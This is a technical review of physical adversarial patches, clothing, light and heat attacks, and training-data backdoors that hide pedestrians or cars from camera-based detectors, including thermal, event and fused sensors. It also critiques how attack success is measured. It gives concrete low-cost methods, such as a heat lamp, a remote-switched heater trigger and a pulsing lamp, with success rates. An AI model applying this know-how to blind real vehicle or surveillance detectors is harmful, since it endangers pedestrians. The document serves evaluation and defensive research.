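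The physical tests cover much less than the simulation and include no real fog or rain. A person walked from 5 to 30 metres away from a camera mounted 5 metres up, in good and in poor light. Poor light cut 2 to 5 metres from the range at which the detectors reliably found people in plain clothes. The pattern shortened that range further, especially for the YOLO models. This matches the combined effect in the simulation, but the results are plots of individual detections, without a success rate for each light level.

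The main physical result is an attack success rate (ASR) of 74.8% on YOLOv5, based on 392 detection failures in 525 real images. This figure is not broken down by lighting. In a separate test of postures, the detector found people in plain clothes every time, but found people wearing the pattern only 9% of the time when they stood still and 36% when they walked. The pattern must therefore have caused nearly all of the misses in that test. The higher figure in the abstract, 89.7% on YOLOv2, comes from rendered images.

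### Does darkness help the attacker?

Other physical tests contradict the conclusion from AttackScenes. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that a printed patch became less effective as the light increased over five levels. *SwitchPatch* (2025) also reports more success at 8 pm than at 2 pm, but its attacker activates the patch with a coloured torch, which sunlight overpowers, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary prints.

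The disagreement is partly about what counts as the attack's effect. A detector will probably miss more people wearing a pattern in the dark, but it is much less certain how many of those misses are due to the pattern. In AttackScenes, the pattern's contribution ranged from 49 points lower in darkness than in bright light to 14 points higher, depending on the detector, the pose and the pattern. In the simulation for *AdvSerial*, the pattern raised the failure rate by about 8 points more at night than in sunshine, but lowered AP by about 7 points less.

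Results also depend on how dark the scene is. The scenes in AttackScenes don't get dark enough to cause the detector trouble, while the simulated night in *AdvSerial* made it miss almost a third of people in plain clothes. Exposure could reverse the result again, because a camera loses the pattern on a sunlit shirt if it doesn't adjust in time to avoid overexposing it. REAP, a benchmark of patches on road signs, also found that realistic relighting greatly affects the measured success of attacks. The evidence on how light affects backdoors is similarly mixed.

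Measuring a printed pattern's effect on detection by a street camera at night would require filming the same people in plain and in patterned clothes, with the same exposure settings, and counting how often the detector misses them in each. *AdvSerial* made this nighttime comparison only in a simulator.

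## Do thermal and other special cameras resist attack at night?

In the dark, an ordinary camera records little of a pedestrian or the pattern on their clothes. Some developers therefore add a camera that doesn't rely on reflected light. Zoox and Nuro, for example, have put thermal cameras on their self-driving vehicles, according to *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have also tried event cameras, which react to changes in brightness. Many ordinary cameras now use high dynamic range (HDR), which merges several exposures to keep detail in both glare and shadow.

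These cameras change how a printed pattern appears to the detector, but they also give the attacker something new to manipulate:

| Camera | What it records | Effect on a printed pattern | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal | Heat that objects emit | Pattern mostly disappears | Hot or cold materials, heat sources |
| Event | Brightness changes at each pixel | Colour disappears, strong edges remain when the wearer moves | High-contrast clothing |
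| HDR | Several exposures, merged | Pattern survives, perhaps better than before | Light that changes between exposures |

### Patterns made of heat

Thermal cameras record infrared radiation at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres. Ink barely changes how much of this radiation a shirt gives off, so most of the printed patterns described so far fail against thermal cameras. An attacker instead needs materials that differ in temperature. Zhu, Li and colleagues hid people from a thermal version of YOLOv3 with a board of light bulbs (*Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, 2021). The board cost about $5 and reduced average precision by 34.5% in recorded video, according to a survey of thermal attacks by Aaryan and Zhou (*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, 2026). Later designs use insulating materials or hot and cold patches.

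Backdoors need a different trigger too, because a coloured sticker becomes a grey patch with little detail in a thermal image. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) used an electric heater attached to a sign. It cost less than $5, and the attacker can switch it by remote control. Passers-by see no change when it heats up. The researchers poisoned the training data in two ways. In the object-affecting attack, a trigger on or beside a car affects only that car. In the range-affecting attack, a single trigger by the road affects every car within a set distance of it in the image.

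They also wanted the backdoor to respond only at a chosen temperature. At first, triggers outside the chosen range activated it more than half the time. They fixed this by adding training images that showed the trigger at the wrong temperature with correct annotations.

The success rate here is the number of cars that the trigger hides, divided by the number that the backdoored detector finds without it. These are the results for hiding real cars from YOLOv5:

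| Trigger | Condition chosen in training | ASR, condition met | ASR, condition not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the car | 26.6 °C or cooler | 98.4% | 8.7% |
| Beside the car | 36.8 °C or warmer | 95.7% | 9.4% |
| By the road, 26.6 °C | Car within 400 pixels | 95.6% | 6.6% |
| By the road, 36.8 °C | Car within 600 pixels | 97.9% | 6.4% |

The last column is a control, in which the same device at the wrong temperature rarely hid the car, so the device can't have caused most of the misses just by blocking the view. In digital tests, the attack aimed to make the detector label cars as people. It succeeded 53% of the time when 1% of the training images were poisoned, 85% at 2% and 97% at 10%.

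The attack's physical success rates would probably be lower in a new location, since the training and test images seem to come from the same few recordings in a car park and at a junction. All the targets were cars, so the tests don't show whether the trigger would hide pedestrians.

The air temperature was 30 to 32 °C, which may matter a good deal. Yin and colleagues fitted a formula that links an object's temperature T, apparently in °C, to its pixel value p between 0 and 255:

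p = 1.4221 × 10⁻⁴ · T⁴ − 15.476

It gives about 56 for a trigger at 26.6 °C and 245 for one at 36.8 °C, so one looks dark and the other bright. But many thermal cameras adjust their contrast to the scene. On a freezing night, both triggers might be among the warmest things in view and look equally bright, so the attacker could no longer control the backdoor by temperature. Nobody seems to have tested this.

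### A heat lamp beside the road

Bhupathiraju and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit the contrast adjustment to hide another person by putting a very hot object in the camera's view, without touching the person or the detector. They used a $20 ceramic reptile-heating lamp that reaches 240 °C.

A thermal sensor distinguishes thousands of heat levels, which the camera has to squeeze into 256 shades of grey. Under some conditions it does this with a simple linear formula:

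I(out) = α · 255 · (I − I(min)) / (I(max) − I(min))

I is the sensor's reading for a pixel, I(min) and I(max) are the lowest and highest readings in the whole image, and α is a constant, about 0.83 for one of the cameras. Suppose the coolest part of a scene reads 6,500 and a pedestrian, the warmest thing in it, reads 7,250. The pedestrian then appears bright grey, with a value of 212. If a lamp with a reading of 14,000 comes into view, it raises I(max), and the pedestrian's value falls to 21, almost black, even though their body is as warm as before.

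In the laboratory, the lamp reduced a pedestrian's brightness by 91% from 2 metres away and by 50% from 20 metres. The pedestrian's position made no difference. Outdoors at night, three detectors found a pedestrian at least 96% of the time without the lamp. With the lamp 5 metres from the camera, they never found the pedestrian in images from two of the three cameras. In images from the third, the best detector found the pedestrian up to 46% of the time. The detectors also never found the pedestrian in daylight images from the first two cameras, which is expected because the attack doesn't depend on visible light.

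Bhupathiraju and colleagues then drove a car at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lamp. The detectors missed the pedestrian in 93% to 100% of images from the two vulnerable cameras and in 43% to 78% from the third.

However, cameras normally use the linear formula only when the temperatures in a scene are spread widely enough. In the night test, the researchers chose a setting that forced one of the vulnerable cameras to use it. With a typical setting, about 19% of the images in a public driving dataset would trigger the formula. The 100% miss rate is therefore for a camera using the linear formula, not for an average night drive.

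The lamp can also make detectors report people who aren't there. Thermal cameras regularly measure and subtract their own drift, and this calibration can also subtract a steady heat source that is in view. When the source is gone, the subtraction leaves a dark mark in its shape until the next calibration, often minutes later. With a person-shaped source, detectors reported a false pedestrian in at least 92%, 84% and 55% of images from the three cameras at 40 km/h. But the source had to be close during calibration, half a metre from two of the cameras and 3 metres from the other. A reflection inside the lens can have a similar effect, but it worked in only 24% to 76% of images when the camera was moving at walking pace.

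### Clothing that fools an event camera

An event camera doesn't take whole pictures. Each pixel works independently and reports an event whenever its brightness has changed by a set ratio:

|log L(now) − log L(at the last event)| ≥ θ

L is the brightness and θ is the threshold. The camera reacts within microseconds and handles very large differences in light. Dim lighting affects it less because it responds to ratios of brightness, and halving the light on a shirt leaves the white areas just as many times brighter than the black ones. This helps the detector see a person at dusk, but it should also preserve a black-and-white attack pattern. Patterns that depend on particular colours should work less well, although direct tests of ordinary patches on event cameras are lacking.

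Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, designed clothing covered in small black and white squares. Their software renders a moving person in the clothing, converts the video into simulated events, and adjusts the squares to lower the RVT detector's scores. In these digital tests, a pattern on the legs alone hid the person in 22% of sequences, compared with 5% for the upper body alone and 1% for the arms alone. Covering all three raised the rate to 63%. Legs probably matter most because they move most and so produce many events.

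For the physical test, they printed the pattern on paper, assembled it into an outfit and filmed the wearer with a fixed event camera. The success rate is the share of event sequences in which the detector didn't find the person:

| Confidence threshold | Pattern, indoors | Pattern, outdoors | Two ordinary outfits, indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74.3% | 46.0% | 4.3% and 0% |
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 21.6% | 0% and 0% |
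| 0.01 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0% and 0% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the lower outdoor rates to changing light and to more complex, moving backgrounds. This is plausible, since both produce events unrelated to the clothing, but the experiment didn't vary them separately. It also didn't test ordinary clothes outdoors, so there is no baseline to compare the 46% with.

Even indoors, the detector did poorly on people in ordinary clothes, with an average precision of 14.5% to 18.0% at the 0.25 threshold. It usually found the person somewhere in a sequence, but its boxes were unreliable. The pattern lowered average precision to zero, but a detector that was more accurate on the test scenes might resist it better. The study reports no separate result for night, although night use is one of the main reasons to buy such a camera.

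### Pulsed light and merged exposures

HDR doesn't defeat printed patterns and may even help them. Schack and colleagues' patch stopped working when bright light overexposed the image, and HDR is designed to prevent overexposure.

Many HDR cameras take a short and a long exposure one after the other, then merge them on the assumption that the light stayed the same. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues broke this assumption with a rapidly pulsing lamp in *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026). The pulses add more light to some exposures than to others, so the merged image can come out too dark, too bright or low in contrast. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the camera but no access to its software.

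The results varied greatly between cameras. Domeke and colleagues compared the pulses with a steady lamp that put the same measured amount of light on the camera. Frames were at least 80% darker than under the steady lamp in 50.0% of cases on an iPhone 16 Pro, 33.7% on a Wyze security camera, and none on four other cameras with HDR or similar processing. An ordinary camera without HDR also produced darker frames, but only 1.0% were at least 80% darker.

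The steady lamp is a good control for the timing of the light, but comparing the attack with it overstates the damage. On the Wyze camera, median brightness was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 with the steady lamp and 9.0 with the pulses. The attack therefore left the typical frame only slightly darker than it was with no lamp.

Darkness made the attack much stronger. In a simulation with the lamp 4 metres away, the pulses darkened a night image by 15% to 80%, depending on the lamp's power, but changed a daytime image by less than 4%. The effect weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres.

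Domeke and colleagues also tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, in a parked car with the lamp 3 metres in front of the camera. A traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames. A pedestrian became brighter and, by the study's contrast measure, stood out more from the background, though glare and a dark band covered part of the road. The display stopped showing a planned or blocked path. Domeke and colleagues did not measure missed detections, and they state that the study doesn't establish a failure of detection, sensor fusion or vehicle control.

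Other attacks use light in simpler ways. A strong steady beam can blind a camera, and a projector or laser can put a pattern on an object. Many sensors read an image row by row, so a lamp flickering at the right rate can add stripes to it. Attackers can also use near-infrared light, which people can't see but many cameras record. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer et al., 2025) reports an attack that costs less than $50 and takes a few tens of seconds to set up.

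### Does combining cameras help?

Whether an attacker has to fool every sensor at once depends on how the system combines them. The usual argument for combining sensors is that the attacker does. If a car brakes when either its visible-light camera or its thermal camera detects a person, hiding someone means defeating both cameras, but a phantom person in either one makes the car brake. If both cameras have to agree, phantoms are harder to create, but an attacker can hide someone by defeating just one camera.

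Many systems instead use a neural network that learns how to combine the two images, and the attacker may then need to alter only one. Bhupathiraju and colleagues changed the thermal images in a driving dataset to simulate the heat lamp and left the visible-light images untouched. The mAP for pedestrians, which had been at least 0.94 on both fusion models tested, fell by 0.80 on one and 0.31 on the other. Simulated lens reflections made one model detect a false pedestrian in up to 91% of images and the other in up to 98%. The model with the 98% rate gives priority to thermal features because its designers expected visible-light images to be poor in bad lighting. Aaryan and Zhou warn about trusting thermal evidence in this way after dark.

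An attacker can also target visible and thermal cameras at once. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, made a shirt and trousers from printed fabric and thin aluminium film, which looks cold to a thermal camera. Each 25 mm square can be either fabric or film. Film can't carry a printed colour, so the optimiser has to divide the surface between the colour pattern and the thermal pattern. At each step, it fixes the material of a random 70% of the squares and adjusts their colours, while updating the material of the rest.

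Five volunteers wore the clothes indoors and outdoors, at 2 to 15 metres and from all sides, which gave 5,220 pairs of images across all the outfits. These are the shares of people missed:

| | Images merged first | Features merged | Detections merged | Visible-light only | Thermal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 15.2% | 19.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Earlier patch for both cameras | 33.4% | 33.3% | 27.6% | 21.0% | 22.2% |
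| Fabric and film | 73.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| **Misses added by fabric and film** | 58 points | 57 points | 64 points | 52 points | 53 points |

The three fusion detectors were no more resistant than the two single-camera ones. This doesn't prove fusion is useless, because the detectors also differed in other ways and the attackers optimised the clothing for each design. The 0.6 confidence threshold also helped the attack.

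The last two columns are more relevant to a car that brakes when either camera detects someone. If both rates come from the same pairs of images, both cameras missed the wearer in 26% to 61% of the pairs. If the misses were independent, the figure would be about 39%. Two separate detectors would then protect noticeably better than either one alone, but far less than a designer might hope. Zhu and colleagues don't report the combined rate.

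An attacker who doesn't know how the target merges its cameras' output can still succeed by designing for several merging methods at once. In digital tests, clothing designed for a detector that merges the images before detecting people hid them only 11% of the time from a detector that merges separate detections. But clothing optimised against all the merging methods together succeeded in 76% to 99% of cases on four types of detector that it wasn't trained on.

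A pulsing lamp or a printed shirt would not affect radar or LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. These sensors might still detect a pedestrian whom both cameras miss, but LiDAR loses range in fog and radar gives too little detail to identify many objects. Domeke and colleagues leave a test with these sensors to future work.

The case for combining cameras is also weakest in the dark, because a visible-light camera that records almost nothing can't correct a thermal camera that a heat source has fooled. The attacker may then have to fool only one sensor. Zhu and colleagues filmed from morning until nightfall but don't report results by light level, so their 74% to 79% attack success rates on fusion detectors may be too high or too low for a street at night.

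## What do occlusion and crowds do to an attack?

Suppose someone in an adversarial T-shirt walks along a busy pavement. A parked car hides their legs, which removes some of the evidence that a person is there. A shoulder bag covers part of the print, which removes some of the pattern. A friend walking close beside them adds detection boxes that overlap the wearer's, which can change what non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes and how a tester scores the result. Each of these can help or hinder the attack, and a single success rate for "a crowd" combines all three effects.

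### When something covers the person

An object in front of a pedestrian usually lowers the detector's score for them, so an attack doesn't have to lower it as much to cause a miss. This helps the attacker most when the object leaves the pattern on the pedestrian's shirt visible, as when a car hides only their legs. If a wall hides everything below the neck, the camera can't see the pattern, so any miss is due to the wall.

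Occlusion can also cause a correct detection to be scored as a miss. Some datasets annotate the whole body, including the hidden part. If the annotated box is 200 pixels high and the detector draws a perfect box around the visible top 90 pixels, the IoU is only 0.45.

A patch covers part of the person too. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, control for this with a plain grey square of the same size in the same place. They count the attack only on people whom the model still finds behind the grey square:

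conditional ASR = people found with the grey square but missed with the patch / people found with the grey square

The patch was half as wide as the shorter side of the person's box, so its area was an eighth of the box's when the box was twice as tall as it was wide. Six of the eleven models were object detectors. The other five were vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and return box coordinates as text.

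The control made a large difference for one of these, MiniCPM-V 4.6. On 999 street images from the self-driving company Waymo, the model found 51% of pedestrians with nothing pasted on them and 37% with the grey square. The adversarial patch hid only 9.6% of the pedestrians the model found with the grey square. Counting every missed pedestrian as a success would have given the attack a success rate of up to 67%. For another model, InternVL3-2B, the grey square slightly raised the share of pedestrians found, from 28% to 31%, so covering the torso doesn't always make detection harder.

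Grey controls aren't new. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) used one to rule out occlusion as the cause of a drop in performance.

### When something covers the pattern

*DePatch* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) masked 10%, 20% or 30% of a patch and left the rest of the person in view, which separates the effect of hiding the patch from the effect of hiding the person. The table gives YOLOv2's average precision (AP) on photographs of pedestrians. Clean AP is about 100 by definition, and a lower AP means a stronger attack.

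| | Nothing masked | 10% masked | 20% masked | 30% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 33 | 51 | 60 | 75 |
| Texture of Hu and colleagues | 37 | 52 | 72 | 87 |
| DePatch | 20 | 22 | 28 | 46 |

The masks alone caused almost no misses, as the row for random noise shows. Masking 30% of the older patch removed about two thirds of its effect. The texture lost even more, even though its designers optimised it so that any crop would work. This may be because a crop is still an unbroken piece of the pattern, while a mask puts something foreign in the middle of it.

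DePatch tolerates masking better because it was optimised with parts of it erased. At each step, the software divides the patch into a grid, makes randomly chosen blocks transparent, and shifts the grid so that the cuts fall in different places. The grid grows from 2 × 2 to 6 × 6 blocks during training, and the erased share repeatedly rises from 20% to 50%. The patch's effect therefore can't depend on distant parts of the pattern working together. Some of the improvement also comes from a different loss function. Without that loss function, AP was 25 with nothing masked and 52 with 30% masked.

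In Cheng and colleagues' tests on COCO, masking barely affected the patch of Thys and colleagues, whose AP went from 53 to an average of 54 across the three levels. This makes it less clear that the older patches' fragility is a general flaw, as Cheng and colleagues treat it. Many people in COCO are already cut off or partly hidden, and the patch was weaker to begin with.

In a physical test, three people wore the patterns as posters on their chests and covered them with one hand or both. These are the shares of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the wearer:

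| Poster | One hand | Both hands |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 2% | 0% |
| Xu and colleagues | 69% | 8% |
| Hu and colleagues | 70% | 29% |
| DePatch | 96% | 81% |

A second hand made every poster less effective. These figures are harder to compare with those for uncovered posters because the distance in the hand tests is unclear. Xu and colleagues' poster did slightly better under one hand than uncovered at any of three distances (17% to 67%). A raised arm may itself make a person harder to detect, but we can't check this without a test of people in plain clothes.

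Full garments withstood occlusion better than posters, probably because hands cover a smaller share of them. With both hands over the pattern, the attack succeeded in 55% of frames for clothes with Hu and colleagues' texture and 86% for DePatch clothes. In *AdvOcl*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2024) also designed a natural-looking clothing pattern with occlusion in mind.

The wearer's own body can also hide part of a pattern. Yuan and Zhang point out that software that pastes a flat patch into an image can keep the patch facing the camera when a real one would have turned partly out of sight. In close views from the side, this method sometimes predicted high success where the printed patch almost never worked.

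Comparable measurements for backdoor triggers are hard to find. The effect of occlusion probably depends heavily on the trigger's size. Dunnett and colleagues made their blue square a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side, so a hand would usually cover all of it or none of it, whereas a T-shirt used as a trigger can be half covered and still be partly visible.

### When neighbours' boxes overlap

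In a crowd, NMS can delete a correctly detected person without any attack. Suppose two people stand close together, each with a true box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and one box lies 30 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 70 × 200 = 14,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 14,000 = 26,000, so their IoU is 14,000 / 26,000 = 0.54. If NMS deletes any box whose IoU with a higher-scoring box exceeds 0.5, it keeps only one person's box, even though the detector found both people.

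For two boxes of equal size, with width w and a sideways shift of d, the formula is

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, NMS deletes the lower-scoring of two equal-sized boxes if they are shifted sideways by less than a third of their width. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces that limit to about 18% of the width, but leaves more duplicate boxes around everyone. People at different distances from the camera are less likely to lose a box, because their boxes differ in size. For example, a box of 50 × 100 pixels inside one of 100 × 200 has an IoU of 0.25 with it.

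Suppose the detector gives Anna, who is in front, a score of 0.9 and Ben, who is partly behind her, a score of 0.6. Both scores are above the confidence threshold of 0.25, but non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes Ben's box because it overlaps Anna's too much. If Ben wears an adversarial patch, the detector's output therefore doesn't change.

If Anna wears the patch, Ben's presence makes her easier to hide. On her own, she would disappear only if her score fell below 0.25. Next to Ben, she disappears as soon as it falls below 0.6, because NMS then keeps his box and deletes hers. The same patch also makes Ben visible again:

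| | No patch | Anna's patch lowers her score below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Box that remains after NMS | Anna's | Ben's |
| Does any box overlap Anna by at least 0.5? | Yes | Yes |
| Anna, if each box can count for only one person | Found | Missed |
| Ben, if each box can count for only one person | Missed | Found |
| Recall, if each box can count for only one person | 50% | 50% |

A vehicle might still brake for Ben's box, so hiding Anna doesn't necessarily endanger her. A system that counts people would report one person in both cases.

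NMS-free designs such as DETR avoid this deletion, though they may still fail to tell two overlapping people apart. Attackers can also make NMS remove fewer boxes. *Daedalus*, described in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024), does this to fill the output with objects that don't exist.

### Counting the hidden people correctly

If the patch is worn by someone the detector would miss anyway, a tester who counts every missed wearer will wrongly credit the patch with a success. Dunnett and colleagues measure a hiding backdoor's success as the share of objects with a trigger that the detector misses, including those it would miss without the trigger. Chan and colleagues count only boxes that vanish, but they divide by all boxes of the target class in the clean test set, so objects the detector misses anyway lower the rate.

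Suppose a detector finds 70 people in a crowd of 100 when there are no triggers, and only 35 of those 70 when there are. The attack's success rate is 65% by the formula of Dunnett and colleagues and 35% by that of Chan and colleagues. Liang and colleagues, for their grey square, divide the number of newly hidden people by the number found beforehand, which here is 35 out of 70, or 50%.

If Anna wears the patch, a successful attack can be counted as a failure. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) counts a person as missing if no confident box overlaps their true box at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Ben's box overlaps Anna's with an IoU of 0.54, so this rule would record a failed attack even if the detector missed her. Cao and colleagues use a stricter rule, which requires that no predicted box even touch the person. That is sensible for somebody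 standing alone, but in a dense crowd it would miss nearly every success, because a neighbour's box almost always touches the wearer.

The remedy is to match boxes to people one-to-one and to compare each person with their own clean baseline:

1. Film or render the same arrangement of people with and without the pattern, ideally with a plain patch of the same size as a further control.
2. In each version, match every box to at most one person and every person to at most one box.
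3. Count the attack as successful only for wearers whom the detector finds in the clean version and misses in the attacked one. Report people missed in both versions separately, along with bystanders who appear or disappear.

One-to-one matching isn't enough by itself. In the example, recall is 50% with and without the patch, and only a person-by-person comparison shows that Anna's detection vanished and Ben's reappeared.

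Some boxes remain ambiguous. One halfway between Anna and Ben has an IoU of 0.74 with both, so the matching assigns it more or less arbitrarily. Attacks can produce such boxes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that DePatch sometimes leaves a "person" box in the wrong place. In the Waymo test by Liang and colleagues, the patch worked against the transformer detector RT-DETRv2 in 80.4% of cases, and in 18.7% the model still drew a box that matched neither the person nor the patch. With only one person in each image, such a box is plainly a failure, but in a crowd it could land on a neighbour and count as a correct detection. Inspecting the candidate boxes before NMS can help show whether the wearer's score collapsed or a neighbour's box displaced theirs.

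Dunnett and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by making a separate copy of the image for each object and putting the trigger on only that object. This method makes it clear which object the backdoor should affect, but doesn't show what happens when several people in a group wear the trigger. They tested random trigger positions only on road signs because they considered COCO's images too crowded.

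### Does a denser crowd help the attacker?

The direct evidence on crowd size is very weak. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) reports that its patch can achieve a high success rate when people overlap, but supports this with example images. Ma and colleagues' basketball court and cafeteria videos had many people, but the distance and lighting changed too. Zhu and colleagues average their success rate over angles, distances and scenes. Liang and colleagues kept only images with exactly one person, because vision-language models generally return a single box.

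None of these studies varies the number of people while keeping the light, distance and pose fixed, and no other published test seems to. Spacing will probably matter more than the number of people, because NMS removes boxes that overlap too much. It can remove one of the two boxes when two people walk side by side, whereas twenty people spread across a square may have no overlapping boxes.

### Phantom, a backdoor triggered by overlap

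In *Phantom*, Huo and colleagues deliberately use the competition between boxes. TriPatch's NMS loss concerns the boxes around one wearer, while *Phantom* involves two objects, a victim and a trigger. The backdoor activates when the IoU of their boxes exceeds a set threshold. In one example the trigger is a person and the victim is a sheep, and in another the trigger is a car and the victim is a person.

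The attacker controls the training. They add up to one poisoned image for every ten clean ones, plus a loss term that pushes the scores into a fixed order:

score of trigger > score of victim > score of false object

To make the detector call a sheep a dog, the attacker adds a second box to the annotations, labelled "dog" and slightly to the right of the sheep. Suppose the detector then scores the sheep's box 0.7 and the dog's 0.5. Normally, NMS deletes the dog's box because its score is lower. But if a person with a score of 0.9 overlaps the sheep, NMS deletes the sheep's box instead, and the dog's box survives because it lies further to the side and overlaps the person's box less. To hide the sheep, the attacker adds no second box, so nothing replaces the sheep's box when NMS deletes it.

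This sequence requires NMS to compare boxes of different classes. Many detectors instead run NMS on each class separately. In those detectors, a person's box can't remove a sheep's box, so the training would have to suppress the sheep's score in some other way.

| Hiding attack | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | YOLOv12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on COCO | 81.5% | 83.1% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| ASR on PASCAL VOC | 94.8% | 96.9% | 94.8% | 96.9% |

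Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.5 points. The differences in success rate between detectors on COCO probably mean little, because the rates Huo and colleagues report for their attack there are all multiples of 1/65, which suggests only 65 test cases. With so few, a measured rate of 87.7% is compatible with a true rate between about 78% and 94%.

A more serious problem is that the tables give no miss rate for a clean detector on the same overlapping pairs. A trigger in front of the victim occludes it, so a clean detector would presumably miss some of these victims too.

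Huo and colleagues also show the attack outdoors with real cars and pedestrians. When a person and a car overlap, the detector labels the person "pizza" in one version and doesn't detect them in another. They describe the disappearance as stable across viewpoints and distances but give no success rates for the demonstrations. They also report, again without numbers, that the attack survives several modified forms of NMS. The attack is ineffective on DETR, which doesn't use NMS, and is very sensitive to the trigger's size and position.

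Crowded streets would set off such a backdoor by accident, since pedestrians often overlap parked cars in the image. The umbrella trigger in *CIS-BA* has a similar weakness, because its conditions apply to any person and any umbrella. A distant person whose small box falls under someone else's umbrella in the image also meets them. These accidental triggers make it hard for the attacker to control who disappears, and they give a buyer a better chance of noticing the backdoor. For a backdoor triggered by cars, the most useful check is recall on pedestrians standing in front of a car. Their boxes overlap the car's, but nothing hides them from the camera, so a clean detector should find nearly all of them.

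## Which datasets show difficult scenes, and which show attacks?

Existing street datasets include photographs suitable for measuring a detector's recall on pedestrians in front of cars. Several label darkness, bad weather or occlusion, but they contain no attacks. Attack datasets are mostly smaller and rarely label these conditions. A tester can therefore look up how often a detector misses people at night or in a crowd, but not how many more it misses in those conditions because of an adversarial patch.

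### Crowds and the visible ratio

Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, annotated about 35,000 people in 5,000 images, which a car had recorded in 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The images average seven people each, and some show about 100. For every pedestrian, an annotator drew a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, and software turned it into a full-body box with a width of 0.41 times its height. A second box, the visible-body box, fits tightly around the pixels that belong to the person. Comparing the two gives

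visible ratio = area of visible-body box / area of full-body box

The occluded share is 1 minus the visible ratio, which is the area of the visible box divided by the area of the full box. If a parked car hides all but the top 90 pixels of a 200-pixel-high person, and both boxes are equally wide, the visible ratio is 0.45 and the person is 55% occluded. The CityPersons paper calls the visible ratio the "occlusion ratio", which can't be right, because a fully visible person would then be 100% occluded. Its standard test subset allows occlusion of up to 0.35, so a tester who used the printed formula would select mostly hidden people.

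The visible ratio is a poor guide to whether a patch is in view, because it compares boxes, not pixels. A shoulder bag that covers a chest patch doesn't shrink the visible-body box, so the ratio stays the same even though the pattern is hidden. The position of the visible-body box can also distinguish hidden legs from a hidden chest, which the ratio alone can't do. Hidden legs, which would leave a patterned shirt in view, are probably more common on streets, since Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) note in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* that parked cars and other obstacles usually cover the lower part of the body.

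*CrowdHuman* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) contains denser scenes. The researchers searched Google Images for about 150 phrases, such as "friends at a party", and discarded pictures with few people or little overlap. The remaining images, about 25,000, show an average of 22.6 people each. Every person has a full-body, a visible-body and a head box. By the visible ratio, 30% of the people are at most 30% occluded, 32% are between 30% and 70% occluded, and 38% are more than 70% occluded.

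CrowdHuman averages 2.4 pairs of people per image whose boxes have an IoU above 0.5, compared with 0.32 in CityPersons and 0.02 in COCO. COCO's boxes cover only the visible part of each person, which makes overlaps rarer. NMS with a threshold of 0.5 could therefore remove about two correctly detected people from a typical CrowdHuman image, even without an attack. However, CrowdHuman has no labels for light or distance, and its photographs come from the web and were taken with many cameras.

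Occlusion labels mean different things in different datasets. Someone who is 60% hidden is "partial" in CrowdHuman, "moderate" in EuroCity Persons and "heavy" in KAIST, a set of colour and thermal images. To compare results across datasets, a tester has to use the percentages or boxes where they exist.

### Night, weather and thermal images

EuroCity Persons comes closest to showing crowded streets at night. Braun and colleagues drove through 31 cities in 12 countries in all four seasons and annotated about 47,300 images, 7,118 of them taken at night. The night images average five pedestrians each, slightly more than the daytime ones. The labels divide occlusion into four levels, with cut-offs at 10%, 40% and 80%, and flag images that have motion blur, lens flare or raindrops. In daylight, the best all-round version of Faster R-CNN had a log-average miss rate of 8.1% on pedestrians who were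 less than 40% occluded and 33.9% on those who were 40% to 80% occluded.

Even this dataset excludes some of the hardest cases from scoring. Where people were too small or too close together to box individually, annotators marked an "ignore region", and a detector isn't penalized for missing people there. Images average 2.8 of these regions at night and 1.9 by day, so a night score probably excludes more of the people who are difficult to see.

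*NightOwls*, by Neumann, Karg and colleagues, contains 279,000 frames from 40 night sequences in three countries. According to a 2024 survey, *Pedestrian Detection in Low-Light Conditions*, the labels include three levels of brightness and three of distance. The survey lists only 42,000 labelled pedestrians, about one for every seven frames, so NightOwls is of little use for studying crowds.

Older datasets for predicting whether pedestrians will cross the road also contain little night footage. Only three of JAAD's 347 clips show night scenes, and PIE has none. *NightSteps* (2026) was a response to this shortage.

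Three datasets pair visible-light with thermal images:

- KAIST, which Hwang, Park and colleagues (2015) describe in *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection*, has 95,328 pairs taken from a car by day and night. It labels three levels of occlusion and uses a person's height in pixels to estimate distance. The 103,128 boxes show only 1,182 different people, so there are far fewer independent cases than the size suggests.
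- LLVIP has 15,488 pairs from fixed cameras at 26 street locations, taken between 6 and 10 pm. Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *LLVIP*, explain that annotators could hardly see people in the visible-light images, so they drew the boxes on the thermal images and copied them across. A visible-light detector may therefore "miss" people whom the camera barely recorded. LLVIP has no occlusion labels, and most people are at a medium distance.
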